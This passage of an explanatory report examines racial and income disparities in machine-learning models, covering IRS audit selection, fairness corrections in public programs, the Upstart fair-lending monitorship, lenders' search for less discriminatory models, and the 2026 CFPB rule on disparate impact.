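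Changing the target reversed the gap. Non-Black claimants would be audited at almost four times the rate of Black claimants, compared with about twice the rate if the IRS knew the true amounts of unpaid tax. Someone who wants equal audit rates would still object, but if audits should follow unpaid tax, the main objection is to the model's errors.

The target also explains only part of the original gap. Actual audit rates differed by 1.96 percentage points, but a model given the true credit overclaims would still leave a gap of 1.08 points. Data collection may account for some of the remainder, because the birth records the IRS uses to check parentage more often lack the father's details when the taxpayer claiming the child is Black. The choice between classification and regression, which was so important for the income disparity, did not explain the racial gap. So a team can't assume that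 a remedy for one disparity will work for another, even at the same agency.

This remedy is also expensive. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income cost the IRS an average of $369.70, compared with $23.09 for other claimants. At the same audit rate, the new target would raise the cost of auditing claimants almost tenfold, although Elzayn and colleagues calculate that the extra tax found would exceed the extra cost. A critic quoted in Thomson Reuters' *How the tax world has responded to Stanford's study* argued that the IRS could not simply adopt the approach, because its mail audits take so little time.

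### What the IRS did

Daniel Werfel, then IRS commissioner, told the chair of the Senate Finance Committee in May 2023 that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion about race. He said the agency was considering a broader target than overclaims of the credit. That September, the IRS (2023) announced that it would conduct far fewer mail audits focused on credits. It had also changed how its risk scores used information about where children live and was piloting two new selection methods.

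According to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, the IRS cut these audits and introduced a new scoring model. One pilot, which began in August 2024, used machine learning to select credit claimants whose business expenses looked doubtful. This tests the researchers' proposal fairly directly, but by May 2025 the IRS had no results to report and had not set a measurable goal for reducing the racial gap.

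A smaller racial gap in audits would not by itself show that a new model had worked, because political changes and staff cuts came at the same time. Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Effort to End Racial Bias Threatened by Trump DEI Mandate* (2025) reported that the Trump administration had eliminated a Treasury group that worked on bias in audits. The IRS opened over 120,000 fewer audits in 2025 than in 2024, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. In September 2026, Hood's *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* reported that audits still focused overwhelmingly on the richest and poorest taxpayers.

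### When late corrections are cheap

The losses in the 2022 study might suggest that correcting a model late in the pipeline is always costly. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, found otherwise. (Rodolfa and Ghani later joined Emily Black on the 2023 paper.) They studied four programs that could help or inspect only a limited number of cases:

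- mental-health outreach to people at risk of returning to jail in Johnson County, Kansas
- safety inspections of apartment buildings in San Jose, California
- support for students at risk of dropping out of school in El Salvador
- a hypothetical service for classroom fundraising projects at risk of failing, based on public data from the website DonorsChoose

They trained ordinary models and then gave each group its own cut-off score, chosen to equalize true positive rates without increasing the total number of cases. They set the cut-offs on one period's data and tested them on data from a later period.

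In Johnson County, where the program had room for 500 people, the original models' true positive rate was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people. The new cut-offs made the two rates nearly equal. In all four problems, the share of selected cases that proved to need attention changed by no more than one percentage point.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that this works because the programs are small. When a program can take only the highest-scoring cases, those just below the cut-off are nearly as likely to need help as those just above it, so swapping some of them barely reduces accuracy. They expect accuracy to fall more when a program has more places or when the model predicts much less well for one group.

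This rules out any general claim that late corrections greatly reduce performance, and the tax study doesn't contradict it. Rodolfa and colleagues corrected the list of cases that each program would act on. Black and her co-authors also imposed monotonicity on the final list, which cost less than 2% of the classifier's revenue. The expensive constraints applied to predictions for the whole population.

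A fairness constraint that sacrifices little performance can still miss a much better model. Audits chosen from the monotonic list collected $3.00 billion, while the same number chosen by regression collected $10.22 billion. Equalizing true positive rates also can't correct a bad prediction target. Jail bookings may be a bad target if they partly reflect where the police patrol.

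## Can practitioners find the cause and the remedy?

The health-care and tax studies relied on unusually good data and on researchers who specialized in the problem. Black and colleagues looked at how people with more ordinary training suggest a cause, which is the first step. One of them ran an exercise in a graduate course on the ethics of machine learning. All 37 participating students had completed a machine-learning course, and about 80% described their knowledge as intermediate.

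The students heard a 45-minute lecture on the pipeline, with examples of harmful choices at each stage. Small teams then chose a field, such as lending or organ transplants. They had 30 minutes to discuss a model and write down what it predicts, what harm it does, which choices might have caused the harm and what might fix it.

Black and colleagues found five recurring difficulties in the students' answers. Students struggled to turn a real problem into a prediction task. For example, the finance team said its model would assess creditworthiness but named no measurable stand-in for it. Students also described harms without saying who was harmed or compared with whom. They had trouble linking a harm to a plausible cause and a cause to a plausible remedy. They also wrote in generalities, blaming "biased data" and proposing to collect more of it.

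The students on the child-welfare team studied a model that predicts which children will run away from foster care. They said it harmed Black communities because it recorded race only as White, Black or Other. Finer categories might help people grouped under Other, but Black families already had a category, and Emily Black and colleagues could not see how the missing detail would have caused the harm. As a remedy, the students proposed choosing training records at random, which would not have added any categories.

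This suggests that a lecture is not enough preparation, but it shows little else. The exercise covered one elective course and had no comparison group, and the researchers themselves judged which answers were plausible. The exercise also did not test whether the Pipeline Card would have helped. The students had no model to work on, so they couldn't test whether an idea shrank the gap. On the other hand, people who choose a course on ethics are probably more alert to these harms than most engineers.

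### What US law asks of lenders

Lenders have data, staff and a legal reason to look for fairer models. In 2021, the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax described the law at the start of a review of the lending company Upstart. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers all kinds of credit, the Fair Housing Act covers home loans, and lenders have long understood both to prohibit two forms of discrimination.

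Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. It can be unlawful even if the lender meant well. It also includes using close proxies, which are features that help a model mainly because they reveal the attribute. An applicant's immediate neighborhood can be a close proxy for race, since many American neighborhoods are racially segregated.

Disparate impact concerns practices that are neutral on their face but have unequal effects. The test has three steps:

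1. Does the model disproportionately disadvantage a protected group?
2. If so, does it serve a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will repay?
3. If it does, could another model serve that need with a smaller disadvantage?

A model that passes the third step is a less discriminatory alternative, and a lender that keeps its original model anyway may be breaking the law. In court, the lender has to establish the business need, and the challenger has to show that the alternative exists.

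The two doctrines are awkward to follow together. A lender has to know or estimate applicants' race to look for a less discriminatory alternative, but it must not use race to decide who gets a loan.

### The Upstart case

Upstart's model predicts how likely borrowers are to default or repay early. It uses credit records and information about education, such as the incomes of graduates of the applicant's college. In 2020 the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, raised concerns that using education information could disadvantage communities of color. That December, they and Upstart agreed to let Relman Colfax test the model as an independent monitor.

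The monitor divided each group's approval rate by that of a comparison group, such as white applicants when comparing by race. It looked for alternatives if the ratio was below 0.90 and the difference was statistically significant. (The invented bank would score 38/60, or 0.63.) Upstart did not know applicants' race, so the calculations used estimates based on surnames and addresses. Relman Colfax explained in its second report that someone with a 50% chance of being Black counted as half a Black applicant. Only Black applicants had a ratio below 0.90.

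The monitor tried many combinations of Upstart's existing features, tuned the hyperparameters and measured each resulting model's error and approval ratios. It did not use the fairness constraints common in research. Its first report had noted that many academic fairness proposals don't fit the three-step test, and Black and colleagues also quote its warning that some could create new legal risks. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) focuses on two of the candidates, Model 2 and Model 4, which the table compares with the original model.

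| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in points on Upstart's own scale | +4.8 | +15.3 |
| Applicants who would accept a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for the banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Both models improved the ratios for Black and Hispanic applicants, and Model 4 brought every group to at least 0.90. Either model would have raised Upstart's direct revenue, because Upstart earns a fee on each accepted loan, but would have lowered its partners' expected profits. The profit estimates assume that the original model's predictions were correct, which the monitor knew was false.

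The law does not specify how much accuracy an alternative may lose. The monitor chose to allow any loss within the original model's normal range of variation. To test a model, Upstart divides the loans into portions, leaves out each portion in turn, trains the model on the others and measures its error on the one left out. The monitor would accept an alternative if its average error across the portions exceeded the original model's by no more than the standard error of the original's average. The monitor calculated that standard error as 10 points, so Model 2 passed and Model 4 failed.

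Upstart preferred to compare the two models' errors on the same loans and test whether the difference could be due to chance. This is more sensitive to a loss of accuracy, because an unusually hard batch of loans raises both models' errors and so has little effect on the difference between them. But a real loss can be too small to matter to a business. The monitor's rule is meant to allow for that, though its tolerance depends partly on how the test is run. With 15 portions instead of five, s would have been about 5 points, and Model 2 would only just have met it.

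Some evidence suggests that small losses don't last. In a separate experiment, the monitor trained a simplified version of the model and a fairer alternative on older loans. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than the simplified model's on loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019. However, this was not a clean test, because the monitor had used some of the later data to decide which features to remove.

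Upstart updated its model before the analysis was complete, so instead of recommending Model 2, the monitor asked Upstart to apply the method to later versions. Upstart accepted most of the recommendations but not the rule on accuracy, arguing that its business depends on giving investors the most accurate predictions. The two sides were still deadlocked when the review ended, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024). The monitor warned that lenders who insist on equal accuracy will rarely adopt a fairer model, however elaborate their testing.

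Black and colleagues suggest that tools for finding the source of the gap across the whole pipeline might have helped produce an acceptable model sooner. They describe the search as blind, exhaustive, and limited to features, but the monitor also tuned hyperparameters and guided the search with optimization methods. The monitor attributed part of the extra work to safeguards for confidential data, which better diagnostic tools would not remove.

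Still, the search left out much of the pipeline. The training data included only people Upstart had already lent to, so if earlier versions had wrongly rejected some applicants, later versions could not learn from the mistake. The monitor recognized this problem but could not correct it by dropping features. Before the review, Upstart had also stopped grouping colleges by entrance-test scores and started grouping them by graduates' incomes, with an adjustment for colleges that mainly serve minorities. The monitor did not test the effect of this change.

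### Using race only to compare models

The legal advantage that Black and colleagues claim for their approach depends on using protected attributes only to compare finished models. The monitor met this condition, using its estimates of race to calculate the approval ratios but not in any of the candidate models.

The distinction is less clear when a team tests repeatedly. Suppose a modeler changes a feature, sees the racial gap shrink, keeps the change, and does this 150 times. The final model contains no race variable, but information about race has guided every step, much as it would in constrained training. A lawyer at one lender raised this objection in *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), calling repeated tests "a backhanded way of getting to the demographic information". That lender lets modelers run an automatic bias estimate but limits how often they can do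 so.

Other lenders are more comfortable with repeated testing. An engineer at another company said its lawyers had approved a search that used demographic results to decide which designs to try next. A third company had used a form of adversarial training, in which a second model helps reduce bias during training. Upstart also told the monitor it had developed an adversarial method, but the monitor did not check how well it worked. So where a company draws the legal line depends partly on how much risk it will accept. Choosing among finished models is easier to defend than constrained training, but it doesn't keep race out of the development process.

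Repeated testing also creates a statistical problem, because a model chosen for its small measured gap may have a larger gap on new data. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) warn of this in *D-hacking* and compare it to p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report the one that happens to look significant.

Suppose a lender tests 1,000 models that all have a true approval gap of 10 points, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the errors are independent, the best-looking model will have a measured gap of about 6.8 points, but its gap among future applicants will still be 10. In practice, a lender would probably test all the models on the same applicants, so the errors would be partly correlated and the apparent improvement would be smaller. The lender can check by measuring the chosen model's gap again on applicants it did not use in the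 search.

The model that looks fairest in a search may have done well by luck, which is a reason to test it properly but not to stop searching. A cap on the number of tests reduces that risk, but it also makes a real improvement harder to find. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) studied model multiplicity, where many models are nearly equally accurate. They developed ways to sample such models and find the fairest, and concluded that teams should look for fair models deliberately instead of picking any accurate one.

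### How lenders search in practice

For the 2026 study, Black, Bogen and their co-authors interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators from dozens of organizations. Every participant at an institution covered by fair lending law said the institution had a unit responsible for compliance. Companies usually sort models by risk and most closely scrutinize those that approve or price loans. They check features for close proxies, and many then test for disparate impact.

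Most practitioners who find a gap look for an alternative model by removing one feature at a time and retraining. This could reveal that a particular feature widens the gap, but it would miss a gap that depends on several features together or on a poor prediction target. One engineer called this approach "an old school method" that no longer works. A few companies instead built thousands of candidate models with different designs and chose the fairest whose performance was within 1% to 2% of the original's.

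Many lenders also separate the people who build models from those who test them for bias. Modelers may not see data on race or even the test results, because the lender wants to keep race out of the model. One engineer explained that modelers who failed a test would "just be told to change the model", without learning what was wrong. This makes the pipeline-aware procedure almost impossible to follow, because the modelers know which choices went into the model but can't see the gap, and the testers have to learn how the model works from somebody else. Some companies have begun to give both jobs to one team, which finishes the most accurate model before testing it for disparate impact.

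Even when the search succeeds, the business side decides whether to use the result. One vendor described modelers who would reject an alternative that scored 0.49 on a standard performance measure because the original scored 0.50. The same vendor complained that lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, yet won't accept a similar loss to reduce disparate impact. The Upstart monitor had made much the same argument.

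Lenders' practices vary partly because regulators have not said how to test for discrimination or how much performance to give up for fairness. Some teams used that freedom to try better methods, while others did the minimum. One lawyer's company often skipped statistical testing for models that relied on ordinary credit data. Clear guidance has helped in at least one case. After the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator of consumer lending, published a paper on estimating race from surnames and addresses, the method became an industry standard.

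The researchers recruited participants through professional networks and referrals, and do not present them as representative. They did not interview anyone from smaller lenders or state regulators, and people who work in compliance may describe their employer's practices too favorably. The study also relies on participants' accounts, so it can't show how often a search made a deployed model fairer. But many of the obstacles participants described have little to do with technical skill, so training like the students' would not remove them.

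### The 2026 rule on disparate impact

On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published a rule removing disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the rule took effect on July 21. When the agency proposed the change in November 2025, it argued that the act's wording covers only intentional discrimination. Unlike some other civil rights laws, the act does not explicitly mention the effects of a practice.

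Black and colleagues respond that the rule changes the regulator's position but does not settle what the act prohibits, and that courts have consistently found that the act covers disparate impact. Relman Colfax pointed out in 2021 that, according to the official commentary on the earlier regulation, Congress had intended an "effects test" for credit. A court that reads the act this way could still hold a lender liable for disparate impact.

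Other laws remain. In 2015 the Supreme Court recognized disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans but not most personal loans. States can also enforce their own laws. In July 2025 Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest over allegations that included disparate impact from its underwriting model.

Lawsuits may not replace the pressure that regulators used to apply. Participants in the 2026 study said routine examinations by regulators influenced their work more than the risk of being sued. One lawyer said without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review". Even before the rule, the CFPB had said it would not examine lenders for bias or take action against them on statistical evidence alone. The interviews took place before the rule was final, so they can't show whether lenders have since cut back their searches.
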